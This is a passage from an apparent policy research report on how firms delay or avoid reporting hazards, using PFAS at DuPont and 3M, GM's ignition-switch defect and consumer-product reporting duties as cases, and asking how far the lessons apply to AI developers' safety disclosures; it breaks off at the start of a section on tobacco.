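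Wagner also describes a "penalty for knowledge". Some courts excuse a manufacturer whose research was as good as the science of the day allowed, but others do not, and plaintiffs can often choose where to sue. A company whose testing program falls slightly short loses this defense, and the plaintiffs can use any bad results it found. Regulation could also penalize knowledge. A manufacturer that reported a bad result could expect EPA to demand more tests or begin proceedings to restrict the product, while one with nothing to report would probably escape attention. Only about 17% of the notices companies had to file for new chemicals contained any information on long-term safety.

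Wagner's main evidence is a 1984 study by the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science. The study found no toxicity information for about 80% of the 48,523 chemicals that manufacturers could sell without prior testing. Information was also missing for 38% of pesticide ingredients and 25% of drug ingredients, which generally did need testing and approval. The comparison suggests that testing requirements reduce the gaps in toxicity information but still leave many. The figures predate the 2016 reform of the US chemicals law.

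The gaps in toxicity data are weaker evidence that firms chose ignorance to avoid lawsuits. An animal cancer study cost $2 million to $4 million in the mid-1990s, rival manufacturers could use the results for free, and customers mostly assumed that products were safe. Those reasons alone would leave many chemicals untested. Cost is probably not the whole explanation, though. A big seller can spread the expense over more sales, yet 78% of the chemicals produced in the largest quantities had no toxicity data, compared with 76% of those produced in smaller quantities. Fear of liability is a plausible incentive to avoid testing, but its size is unknown because Polinsky and Shavell's argument is purely theoretical, and Wagner noted in 1997 that nobody seemed to have measured how liability rules affect testing for slow-acting harms.

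The incentive to avoid finding out should also be weaker when ignorance offers little protection, either because an injury is immediate or because a disease is so rare that a few cases identify the cause, as the liver cancers at Goodrich's plant did. For other hazards, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2022) proposes liability rules that would make corporations investigate what they have chosen not to know. A rule that presumed harm whenever a firm had not tested would give firms a strong reason to test, but would also make some pay for illnesses that their products had not caused.

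### Innocent reasons for silence

Firms also fail to report hazards without meaning to hide anything. In the economic models, a test reveals the true danger, but early tests seldom do. Wagner distinguishes between gaps in knowledge that more testing would fill and questions that science cannot practically answer. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, a laboratory would need three million exposed animals and three million unexposed ones. Researchers instead use much higher doses and then have to guess what the results mean for people. Viola had the same problem interpreting his rat experiments, so his caution about human risk was reasonable.

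Fear of false alarms can be reasonable too. If 50 of 1,000 products are dangerous, a quick screening test that flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones will flag 45 dangerous products and 190 safe ones. A firm that warned the public after every flag would be wrong about four times in five. That is a good reason to run a second test before warning the public, but a much weaker reason to keep the first result from a regulator.

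In a large company, the person who could recognize a hazard may never see the evidence. Wagner cites a 1983 study of nine companies by George Eads and Peter Reuter, who found that design work passed through so many departments that officials could wrongly assume someone else had checked for safety. Internal divisions at General Motors later caused similar problems. Managers also had reason to delay bad news because they could expect to be in another job before the harm appeared.

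This last explanation only partly excuses executives. Eads and Reuter concluded that senior management's commitment influenced the amount and quality of a company's safety research more than anything else did. Executives who know that bad news does not reach them can change that, and choosing not to has much the same effect as choosing not to test.

### How far this applies to AI developers

*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) identifies four kinds of practice by which firms can obstruct knowledge of risks: influencing what research happens, controlling who sees the results, shaping how far people trust the evidence, and avoiding recognizing a risk. The classification draws on the history of tobacco, drugs and chemicals. The evidence that AI developers use these practices is much stronger for some kinds than for others.

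The strongest evidence is that firms control who sees their results. In April 2025 OpenAI released its GPT-4.1 model without a system card, the document that reports a developer's safety tests, saying the model was not "frontier". Google had published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, according to Fortune (2025). An index of thirty AI agents, described in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, shows that developers publish a lot about what their agents can do but withhold evidence about safety practices. These cases show that developers held back or delayed information, but not that the missing documents contained bad news, since a developer that had run few tests would also have little to publish.

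Companies also tend to describe AI positively to investors. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined over 7,800 filings about AI to the US securities regulator and found that around two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive. Many companies that only use AI file such reports, so the finding is weak evidence about developers in particular.

There is little evidence that AI developers avoid research for fear of what it might show, and for now the claim rests mostly on analogy. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* points out that AI companies carry out a large share of AI safety research and have become less open about the results. It also cites a 2022 study of 100 prominent AI papers, only two of which mentioned any potential negative effects. That suggests neglect across the field rather than companies canceling tests. There is also some evidence against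 the claim, since OpenAI opened a public website in May 2025 showing how it tests models for dangerous capabilities.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses tobacco to show that companies can distort public understanding by discrediting the available evidence, but tobacco is a precedent, not an AI case. Asking for more proof can also delay a rule without anyone acting in bad faith. Some people in AI policy want compelling evidence before governments adopt demanding rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes that position, but describes its supporters as a diverse group of policymakers and researchers and warns against judging them by isolated quotations.

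Some companies do not acknowledge the risks of AI, but it is unclear why. *Unmitigated?* (2026) covers the world's largest companies, including many that do not develop AI. Of the 18 information companies among the top 100, 72% acknowledged the risk of discrimination by AI and 44% the risk of false information, although experts rated the sector extremely vulnerable to both. A company that leaves out a risk may be avoiding it or may never have considered it. OpenAI's "not frontier" label for GPT-4.1 is a more direct example, because the company's own classification determined whether it owed the public a safety report. Some legal duties to report AI risks also depend on the developer's own assessment.

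Ezell and Bucknall list seven categories of policy options:

- improving scientific oversight
- changing the rules on liability and immunity
- moving risk assessment outside the firm
- limiting confidentiality protections
- protecting whistleblowers and others who report risks
- expanding legal privileges
- requiring experiments

Required experiments and outside assessment address the incentive not to test most directly, because the firm no longer decides whether a hazard is investigated. Whistleblower protection and limits on confidentiality can only bring out evidence that already exists. They could even discourage testing that the law doesn't require, if a developer expects the results to leak or surface in court.

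Expanding legal privileges would give companies less reason to stay ignorant, because they could investigate a hazard without creating evidence for a future lawsuit, but injured people would find it harder to learn what the companies had discovered. One compromise would be to keep such findings out of court but require companies to give them to a regulator. *The California Report* tries to avoid the conflict by rewarding openness, and argues that developers would be less exposed to lawsuits if they published their safety practices and let outsiders verify them. Wagner's account of the chemical industry suggests that such protection would change developers' behavior only if they could count on it before they ran the tests.

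Narrowing a reporting duty involves a similar trade-off. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for leading AI developers, wants reporting channels to be "precisely scoped" and tailored to specific impacts. A narrow duty would spare regulators many false alarms, but it would also make it easier for a developer to decide that a worrying result falls outside it.

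## Did the duty to report chemical hazards bring PFAS to regulators in time?

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, when legislators still had vinyl chloride in mind. Section 8(e) of the Act requires companies to report substantial chemical risks to EPA. PFAS are a hard test of this duty because the two main US manufacturers, DuPont and 3M, were already studying them when the duty took effect in January 1977. DuPont learned in 1981 that one of these chemicals passes from mother to fetus. EPA found out almost 20 years later, from a lawyer who was suing the company.

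### What section 8(e) requires

The duty falls on anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical, according to EPA's *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice*. The duty has no exemption for small firms, or for chemicals made only for research or export. A firm may skip reporting only if it knows EPA already has the information.

A firm judges whether a risk is "substantial" by weighing how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. Some effects, such as cancer and birth defects, are so serious that exposure matters little, and it is enough that the chemical is on the market. Other health effects and environmental damage count only if significant exposure is possible. Firms usually have 30 days to report a substantial risk. The deadline was 15 days until 2003, according to EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*.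 Firms must report emergency spills by phone immediately, but have 90 days to report other contamination.

Most of this detail comes from guidance, which EPA acknowledges does not bind companies. The statute requires only that a firm "immediately inform" the agency.

The maximum fine was originally $25,000 for each day of delay. Inflation adjustments had raised it to $32,500 by 2004, and Congress set a new base figure of $37,500 in 2016, according to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller. Before then, a knowing or willful violation could also bring a criminal fine of up to $25,000 a day and a year in prison, as *TSCA §§11, 15, 16, and 17* explains. Managers who run a company's reporting system can be personally liable.

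### What DuPont and 3M found

There are more than 12,000 known PFAS, but most of the early evidence concerns two, PFOA and PFOS. DuPont used PFOA, which it called C8, to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia from 1951. 3M supplied PFOA to DuPont and also made PFOS.

In *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) used the companies' internal papers to reconstruct what the companies had learned. In 1961 DuPont's chief of toxicology, Dorothy Hood, reported that chemicals used in making Teflon enlarged the livers of rats at low doses, and advised handling them "with extreme care". By 1970 a DuPont memo had described C8 as "highly toxic when inhaled". No law yet required the company to report either finding.

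In 1978, when the duty was already in force, a DuPont doctor reviewed the records of 31 exposed workers and found borderline liver readings in 60% of them. The doctor also found raised liver enzymes nearly four times as often in workers near the Teflon process as in a comparison group. The two laboratories that ran the tests for DuPont found the same trends but defined "normal" differently. The company used the more permissive definition and concluded that there was "no conclusive evidence" of a work-related health problem. Some caution was reasonable because 31 records are too few to establish much, but section 8(e) does not require conclusive evidence.

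DuPont and 3M then surveyed workers about their pregnancies. Two of eight pregnancies at DuPont had produced babies with birth defects involving the eyes. A third baby had PFAS in its umbilical cord blood. About 3% of US babies have a major birth defect, so two in eight is high, although a group this small cannot show a cause. The result was harder to dismiss at the time because a 1981 rat study had linked C8 to eye changes in fetuses.

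DuPont moved women away from C8 but told staff this was a precaution. A prepared answer from April 1981 reads, "We know of no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont." That might be defended as literally true, since nobody had proved the cause, but employees reading it could not have guessed that the company knew of two affected babies. A 1980 memo that the two companies shared compared C8's toxicity to that of table salt.

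DuPont was also finding C8 in its neighbors' drinking water, which it had sampled since 1984. In June 1991 it set a provisional safety guideline of 1 part per billion (ppb). According to EPA, one well sample contained 3.9 ppb, and DuPont considered reporting the contamination but decided against it. A draft press release that year said C8 had no known ill effects in people at the levels detected.

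### How long was the gap?

Gaber and colleagues examined 39 documents dating from 1961 to 2006. Robert Bilott, the lawyer who first sued DuPont over PFAS, had obtained them through discovery, and they later went to the UCSF library. To find out what the public could have known, the researchers searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers on PFAS toxicity from 1940 to 2002. They found 595, only 66 of them from before 1980. Comparing the documents with the papers, they concluded that the companies had multiple studies showing harm at least 21 years before public research reported it.

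A plaintiff's lawyer selected the 39 documents, and some evidence was public. 3M's medical director published a paper in 1980 that reported raised levels of fluorochemicals in workers' blood but concluded that the chemicals had done no harm. Studies of liver damage and tumors in animals followed during the 1980s.

The 21 years also measure the delay before publication, not the disclosure lag, and DuPont did send EPA a good deal. When it handed over 41 boxes of PFOA papers in December 2004 and January 2005, the agency found that it already had most of the information. It identified three studies in the boxes that DuPont should have reported earlier. For the disclosure lag, the better evidence is therefore EPA's legal case against DuPont, which dates particular findings:

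| Evidence | DuPont had it | EPA had it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFOA passes from mother to fetus in humans | June 1981 | March 2001, from Bilott | Almost 20 years |
| Drinking water above DuPont's own guideline | 1991 | March 2001, from Bilott | Nearly 10 years |
| Three rat inhalation studies of related chemicals | July and August 1997 | December 2004, from DuPont | Over 7 years |
| Raised PFOA in the blood of 12 residents | About August 2004 | September 2004, from Bilott | About 6 weeks |

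### What the lawsuits added

Bilott filed his first PFAS case in 1998 for the Tennant family, who owned land near the Washington Works plant. The case showed that DuPont had dumped more than 7,100 tons of sludge containing PFOA. On March 6, 2001, Bilott sent EPA copies of documents from the litigation, including the 1981 results and the water tests.

In 2000, 3M gave EPA a large set of its PFAS studies on its own initiative and announced that it would stop making PFOS. In emails that Gaber and colleagues quote, a DuPont lawyer discussing 3M's decision wrote that people at the West Virginia plant now saw that they "must get public first", adding "better late than never".

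EPA filed its case against DuPont in July 2004, more than three years after receiving Bilott's package. The Environmental Working Group, a campaign organization, credits its own petition for the case in its press release *EPA Fines Teflon Maker DuPont for Chemical Cover-Up* (CSRwire, 2005). In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million and spend another $6.25 million on research and school science projects. DuPont told the trade magazine ENR that the settlement "closes the matter" without any admission of liability.

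DuPont had been ready to argue that the 1981 results only confirmed the animal findings it had already reported and were not conclusive evidence of a substantial risk. EPA had the animal data but replied that it had never seen human evidence, which it would have given more weight. DuPont also denied that the water tests supported any conclusion of substantial risk and claimed that EPA had promised not to penalize the company.

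In 2006 3M agreed to pay about $1.5 million for 244 reporting violations, which it had found in a company-wide audit and disclosed to the EPA. The penalty averaged a little over $6,000 per violation, and not all of the violations concerned hazard reports.

The lawsuits also produced new evidence. To settle a class action by residents, DuPont paid for an independent panel of scientists to study the health of people exposed to C8. From 2011 the panel reported links between C8 and kidney and testicular cancer, ulcerative colitis and high blood pressure in pregnancy. More than 3,500 people then received a total of $670.7 million for their injuries, about 65 times the cash penalty in the EPA case. Unlike section 8(e), the litigation got the old evidence to the regulator and funded the large human study that neither the companies nor the government had carried out.

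### From evidence to drinking-water limits

EPA acted locally about a year after Bilott's letter. Under a 2002 emergency order, DuPont agreed to provide clean water to anyone near the plant whose supply contained too much PFOA. But a team formed under a state order had set the threshold at 150 ppb, which was 150 times the guideline DuPont had set for itself in 1991. A household with the 3.9 ppb that DuPont had found that year would not have qualified.

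Later orders cut the threshold to 0.5 ppb in 2006, 0.4 ppb in 2009 and 0.07 ppb in 2017, according to EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements*. EPA attributes the changes to new science and says evidence from the settlement with DuPont helped justify its orders.

The rest of the country waited longer. In 2016 EPA issued an unenforceable advisory level of 0.07 ppb for PFOA and PFOS. The first binding national limits came in April 2024, at 0.004 ppb for each chemical, along with limits on several other PFAS. The action lag from Bilott's letter was 23 years, slightly longer than the disclosure lag before it. By 2024 US manufacturers had stopped using both chemicals. In May 2025 EPA said it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but planned to give water suppliers until 2031 to comply, two years longer than before, and to rescind the limits on the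 other PFAS.

A prompt report in 1981 probably would not have brought all this forward by 20 years, because EPA could do little with such reports. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994), a review by Congress's auditors, found that the agency had used the Act to control only nine chemicals in almost 18 years. EPA had assessed about 2% of the 62,000 chemicals already on the market when it began reviewing new ones.

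This weakness was partly deliberate. According to *To Test or Not to Test* (Creager, 2021), the first draft of the law would have made companies test new chemicals before selling them. The Commerce Department removed that requirement, and after five years of argument Congress passed a compromise that the chemical industry had helped write. To order tests on an existing chemical, EPA generally had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which is hard to do without test results.

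But that obstacle makes the withheld evidence more important, because it was human data, which EPA would have needed to justify ordering tests. Publishing the evidence would also have helped, since outside scientists did little work on PFOA in the 1980s and a health study begun then might have reported well before 2011. DuPont's silence therefore most likely delayed research by years. Any effect on regulation would have come later and is much harder to estimate.

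Even a report that reaches EPA may not reach other scientists. According to The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021), the agency stopped publishing substantial-risk reports in January 2019, and its own staff had trouble getting them. EPA had posted 481 of these reports in 2017. It now directs the public to an online database.

### The 1991 amnesty

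In the early 1990s, EPA suspected that companies were holding back reportable studies. Some firms were weighing each worrying result against other evidence and, in EPA's view, wrongly discounting it. Companies complained that the high penalties discouraged them from searching old files. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) capped penalties at $1 million for any company that agreed to search its files and hand over what it should have reported. The company would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other study.

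These penalties were very low. At the full daily rate, a company could in theory have owed $9.1 million for a study one year overdue. The cap further reduced the penalty per study for firms with a large backlog, since they paid nothing more after the 67th human study or the 167th animal study.

EPA extended the deadline to February 1992, and by 1996 it had reached settlements with 123 companies. Several paid the $1 million maximum, so each had submitted at least 67 studies, and the total across all companies probably ran into the thousands. This is strong evidence that late reporting was common well beyond PFAS, but weaker evidence of deliberate concealment, because a company that had reached the maximum had good reason to submit doubtful studies too.

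DuPont joined the EPA amnesty in July 1991 but did not disclose its 1981 results on mothers and babies. The amnesty still relied on the company to decide which studies were reportable, and nobody at EPA could check its files for omissions.

The program may have made matters worse in the case of the contaminated water. In June 1991, the month DuPont set its guideline, EPA suspended the part of its guidance that covered widespread contamination in order to rewrite it. EPA told companies that the duty to report still applied, but it postponed the audit deadline for such data until six months after the new guidance appeared. The new guidance did not appear until 2003. In a 1996 agreement, EPA promised DuPont no penalties for contamination data that predated the new guidance.

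DuPont argued that this promise covered everything it knew about the water. EPA replied that the promise did not cover 1991 to 1996. The judge admitted "great difficulty making sense" of the documents and declined to dismiss the charge before trial. EPA feared it might recover nothing, so it agreed to count only the years from 1992 to 1996, which reduced the proposed penalty for the water to about $1 million.

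### Why did DuPont not report?

The most charitable explanation is that "substantial risk" is vague. Evidence that a chemical reaches the fetus does not show that it harms the fetus, so a company toxicologist could honestly have doubted that it met the threshold. It was even less clear whether the water data met it, particularly while EPA's guidance was suspended. 3M recently told EPA that parts of the current guidance are still confusing, and the agency planned to publish a new draft in 2026.

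In May 1997, under DuPont's hazardous-waste permit, EPA asked the company for "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont replied a month later and left out the 1981 human data. Vague wording cannot explain this omission, because the request had no substantial-risk threshold for DuPont to interpret.

The size of the penalties is an explanation that better fits the whole period. In 2005, DuPont reported revenue of about $1 billion a year from PFOA. At the 2004 rate, the maximum fine for withholding a report all year would have been $11.9 million, a little over 1% of that revenue. Revenue is not profit, and reporting would not have ended sales overnight, but a company that feared losing even a small part of the business could have expected reporting to cost more than the largest possible fine.

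The company could realistically expect a fine much smaller than the theoretical maximum of $183.8 million that EPA calculated for the 1981 data. No judge had ever awarded the full daily rate for a late report. If the judge had found that the company's silence did not directly disrupt EPA's work, the agency's policy would have divided the sum by 30, to $6.1 million. A five-year limit on penalties could have cut the maximum to $16.6 million, and the two reductions together would have left about $550,000. Before this case, the largest section 8(e) settlements were the $1 million payments under the amnesty.

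Capped settlements continued after the amnesty ended. In 2001 Hewlett-Packard paid $600,000 to settle everything found in an audit of its facilities. This included nine late substantial-risk reports, each of which would otherwise have been a million-dollar case, according to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*.

Some evidence suggests that firms respond to enforcement. EPA's memo on the DuPont settlement records a significant increase in substantial-risk reports and voluntary submissions after the agency filed its first complaint in July 2004. EPA wrote the memo to justify the settlement, and new guidance had come out the year before, so the case may not explain the whole increase. Still, the amnesty and the lawsuit both seem to have brought in reports, the amnesty by reducing the penalties for disclosure and the lawsuit by raising the penalties companies expected for staying silent.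 Before 1991, companies had little reason to expect an amnesty or a lawsuit.

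## What did reporting duties for cars and consumer goods achieve?

DuPont could argue that its evidence on PFAS did not amount to a "substantial risk". US carmakers have had even more room to argue, because their main reporting duty begins only when the company decides that a defect affects safety. In 2000 Congress added a second duty that applies whatever the company has decided. General Motors (GM) had both duties during most of the years it failed to recall cars with a dangerous ignition switch.

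| Duty | What starts it | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Defect notice (cars) | The carmaker decides that a defect is related to safety | 5 working days |
| Section 15(b) report (consumer goods) | The firm has information from which it could reasonably conclude that there is a hazard | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days to investigate |
| Early warning report (cars) | Claims, complaints and repairs, whatever the carmaker concludes | Quarterly |

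A carmaker must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, once it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect is related to safety, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) with GM. The five-day limit for sending this notice was in place by 1971, the date of *FMVSR Interpretation* (Carter, 1971), an official reply to a truck maker that wanted 15 days instead.

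Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act also leaves the firm to judge first whether it must report a hazard, but it requires reporting at a much lower level of certainty. The duty can arise when the firm first has information about a potential hazard (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). The firm may investigate before reporting, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission normally allows no more than 10 working days, according to CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions*.

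The early warning reports come from the TREAD Act, which Congress passed after people died in Ford vehicles whose Firestone tires had failed. Carmakers must send NHTSA counts of complaints, warranty claims and property damage claims involving listed parts, along with every claim that a vehicle killed or injured someone. They must also send many of the technical reports they receive about malfunctions. The reports were meant to help the agency "promptly identify defects", according to NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects*.

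### Why a carmaker gains by not deciding

Suppose two carmakers each receive thirty reports of steering failures in January. The first meets in February, agrees that the cars have a safety defect, and then has five working days to notify NHTSA. The second asks its engineers to find the exact cause, which takes until November. It can say that it had nothing to report before then because it had not yet decided there was a defect. Notifying NHTSA also commits a company to a recall, so delaying the decision delays a large expense.

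The government tried to close this gap in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1987), a case about the brakes on GM's 1980 X-cars. It alleged that GM had determined "or should have determined" that parts of the braking system were at fault. Under this standard, a carmaker gains less by putting off the decision. But the government then has to prove what a reasonable company would have concluded, and most of the evidence for that is in the company's files.

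### The ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several related cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a driver's knee could move the key from "run" to "accessory", which shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM's engineers knew before production began in 2002 that a prototype had failed the company's specification, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*). The engineer in charge of the switch, Ray DeGiorgio, approved it anyway.

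GM staff, journalists and customers began to report stalls in 2004 and 2005. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), an investigation that GM commissioned from an outside law firm, describes a notice that GM sent to dealers, but not to customers, in February 2005. The notice explained the cause of the stalls and suggested that customers take unessential items off their key chains. GM also rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car, and in June 2005 it told the public that the fault was not a safety concern.

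GM's engineers seem to have believed that the fault was an inconvenience. They thought a driver could steer a stalled car to the side of the road, and those investigating the Cobalt did not understand that the air bags would fail. As long as they classed the fault this way, the five-day reporting limit did not apply, and GM's committees debated whether a repair was worth the money.

In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a new switch with a stronger spring and a longer plunger, the part that holds the key in position. The supplier began making it sometime after June 26, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. The new switch kept the old part number, so GM's safety investigators had no reason to think the part had changed. For years they could not explain why accident data for Cobalts looked so different before and after the 2008 model year.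 When they asked DeGiorgio, he said the switch was the same. He later said under oath that he did not remember authorizing the change, and he denied doing anything wrong, Fortune (2014) reported.

By 2011 GM staff knew that air bags were repeatedly failing in Cobalts and that the switch might be to blame. The company's outside lawyers warned that a court might award punitive damages for the years of inaction. Prosecutors said that by spring 2012, investigators and some supervisors and company lawyers knew that the switch could disable the air bags.

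GM still did not notify NHTSA for about 20 months. Staff kept the investigation "offline", meaning outside the normal recall process, until the company was ready to explain and handle the problem. This delayed the formal decision that would most clearly have started the five-day limit. Meanwhile, dealers sold used cars with GM certificates stating that the cars' ignition systems met all safety standards.

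### What NHTSA already had

Between 2003 and 2013, GM sent NHTSA about 15,600 technical reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the cars it later recalled, according to *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general. About 90 of the death and injury reports involved at least one death. One of the reports GM sent, from March 2005, described a car stalling on a highway after a GM employee's knee hit the key holder. NHTSA therefore learned about the stalling within about a year of GM's engineers starting to investigate it.

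In 2007, NHTSA received two reports linking the Cobalt's ignition switch to air bags that had not deployed. After a fatal Cobalt crash, a Wisconsin state trooper concluded that the switch had probably slipped to "accessory" and kept the air bags from deploying. The trooper had searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about Cobalts switching off, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the ignition or key chain. GM gave NHTSA the trooper's report that June. Two employees in the agency's defects office reviewed it, but neither noted the explanation. NHTSA's crash investigators had suggested the same cause in April, but the defects office told the auditors that its staff had not reviewed the investigators' report.

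In September 2007 a member of the defects office proposed an investigation of the air bags, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. A panel turned the proposal down in November without recording why. Staff told the auditors that the panel had blamed unworn seat belts and the cars' having left the road. One investigator had also found that complaints about the air bags were about as common as those for similar cars. A senior official thought the case looked like "one we want to jump on", and the office assigned an employee to watch for further crashes. That employee left in 2008 and nobody took over the task.

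The way carmakers categorized their reports made the pattern harder to see. NHTSA had 24 codes for vehicles that may contain over 15,000 components, and it would not advise companies on which code to use. GM coded one report of the key being knocked as "Engine and Engine Cooling" and another as "Electrical", and it coded the Wisconsin crash as involving none of the listed parts. NHTSA staff said some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" to avoid reporting a fire.

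NHTSA had the power to inspect companies' records but had never used it to check these reports. The head of the defects office told the auditors that it relied on the "honor system". One manufacturer failed to report about 1,700 death and injury claims. NHTSA staff asked about inconsistencies in its figures, but the company admitted the failure only in October 2014, more than two years later.

The DOT Office of Inspector General's audit shows that NHTSA had enough evidence to open an investigation in 2007. The audit does not clear GM, because it did not examine whether the company had told NHTSA everything. Republican staff on the House Energy and Commerce Committee also found missed opportunities at the agency (*Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2014). The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a campaign group, criticized Valukas for ignoring the death reports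 that GM itself had filed.

### How the Melton lawsuit found the changed part

Brooke Melton died in 2010 when her 2005 Cobalt crashed. Her family sued GM, and their lawyer, Lance Cooper, hired an engineer, Mark Hood, to examine the car's ignition switch. Hood collected other switches from wrecked Cobalts in salvage yards, measured how easily they turned and then took them apart. He told the National Society of Professional Engineers that once he had done so, it was "pretty obvious" that someone had changed the plunger.

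*General Motors Ignition Switch* (2014), a set of slides from Hood's firm, McSwain Engineering, shows how large the change was. The plunger was 10.6 mm long in the 2005 switch and 12.2 mm in a new replacement. Turning the key from "run" to "accessory" took 9.24 newton-centimeters of torque in the 2005 switch and 17.57 in the replacement, almost twice as much.

Cooper then questioned GM's engineers under oath. According to The Fiscal Times, DeGiorgio answered in April 2013, "We certainly did not approve a detent plunger design change." GM settled with the family on confidential terms. Congressional investigators later found a document, signed by a GM engineer, that authorized the change to increase the torque (CNNMoney, 2014).

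Legal discovery probably contributed less here than it did with PFAS. It let Cooper question the engineers, but Hood found the change by comparing parts that anyone could have bought, and the signed document seems to have surfaced only after the recall. The lawsuit mainly helped by giving someone outside GM a reason to take the switches apart. GM's own safety staff had investigated the air bags for years without doing so. Valukas (2014), in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, told the Senate that the staff understood the switch had changed only after Hood compared the parts. The finding was a "bombshell" to GM's outside lawyers, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), but the company took another 10 months to recall the cars.

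### The recall and the penalties

GM recalled 619,122 cars on February 7, 2014, and expanded the recall to almost 2.2 million by the end of March. The recall came six years and eight months after NHTSA received the trooper's report. By September 2015, the fund that GM set up for victims had accepted 124 death claims and 275 claims for serious injuries, according to IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015). GM itself had acknowledged only 15 deaths.

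In May 2014 GM admitted that it had missed the five-day deadline and agreed to pay $35 million, or about $16 a car. This was the most the law allowed for a related series of violations. Each car counted as a separate violation with a penalty of up to $7,000, so without the cap GM could in theory have owed over $15 billion.

The criminal case cost GM much more. In September 2015 the company agreed to forfeit $900 million, and prosecutors agreed to drop charges of fraud and concealing the defect from NHTSA if it kept to the terms for three years. The charges covered only spring 2012 to February 2014, not the ten years before that, when GM's engineers knew the switch turned too easily but had not accepted that it was dangerous.

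### Late reports on consumer goods

A reporting threshold like section 15(b)'s would probably have required GM to report by 2011, when its staff suspected the switch but had not confirmed it. Even with this lower threshold, some manufacturers of consumer goods have reported late. The exercise company Peloton began receiving reports in December 2018 of people being pulled under one of its treadmills. By the time it told the regulator, it had more than 150 reports of people, pets or objects being pulled under, including one of a child's death. In January 2023 it agreed to pay about $19 million for reporting late and for distributing recalled treadmills.

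Criminal cases are rare. The first one against a company under the Act ended in 2021, when the Chinese appliance maker Gree agreed to a $91 million penalty for failing to report dehumidifiers that could catch fire. In 2023 a jury convicted two executives at a related US company of failing to report.

These cases show that penalties can be large, but there is little evidence on whether fines or deadlines have shortened delays. Comparing delays in penalized cases before and after fines rose would not settle this, because the Commission penalizes only the late reports it discovers. Tougher enforcement might uncover older cases and make the average delay look longer.

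### Would a better trigger have been enough?

NHTSA's settlement with GM addressed the incentive to put off a decision. It barred GM from delaying a recall meeting on the grounds that staff had not yet found the exact cause of a defect or a way to repair it. GM also had to give NHTSA a monthly list of every safety issue it was considering in cars already on the road. Had this requirement existed earlier, the switch would have appeared on a list while engineers were still arguing about it. The requirement applied only to GM and lasted one year, but the ban on delaying meetings had no end date.

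Requiring companies to report earlier would have sent more reports to an office that already could not keep up. NHTSA received about 1.6 million records in a decade, when it had eight people to screen for defects and four to analyze early warning data. In 2014, one employee spent roughly half of each working day doing the first check of all consumer complaints, about 330 a day, which left less than 45 seconds for each. Only 27 of 926 complaints about the affected cars got past this first check between early 2013 and the recall.

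Some failures had more to do with file formats than with the volume of reports. In 2012 GM began sending most of its documents as .docx files, which NHTSA's screening software could not read. Before the recall, staff reviewed only one of 13 reports on Cobalt air bags that may have concerned the ignition switch. They noticed the file-format problem only after the recall.

The early warning data did contain a useful signal. In 2011 NHTSA compared 22 vehicles with possible air bag problems. The Cobalt ranked only 15th for consumer complaints, the agency's main source of leads, but fourth for deaths and second for injuries in the carmakers' reports. These rankings could not identify the cause. NHTSA's lawyers said the agency could force a recall without knowing the cause if it showed that a defect was serious and frequent, but the manager who oversaw proposals for new investigations expected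 staff to find the cause as well.

The NHTSA staff who read the statistical results had no background in statistics, and three people assigned to air bags had no training in air bags. NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations in 2015, but the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) found that the agency had written a training plan for its investigators and had not carried it out. By 2023 the defects office had modernized its data systems but was still missing its own deadlines for investigations.

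## How did court-ordered disclosure change tobacco regulation?

Like NHTSA with GM's ignition switch, the US government had evidence against cigarettes long before using it. In January 1964 the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men, but Congress gave no agency general power over cigarettes until 2009. Between those dates, a leak and a series of lawsuits brought out tens of millions of pages of company papers, which often get credit for the change. They deserve some of it, but several steps towards regulation happened without them, and one important step failed despite the evidence they provided.

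### What the companies wrote in private

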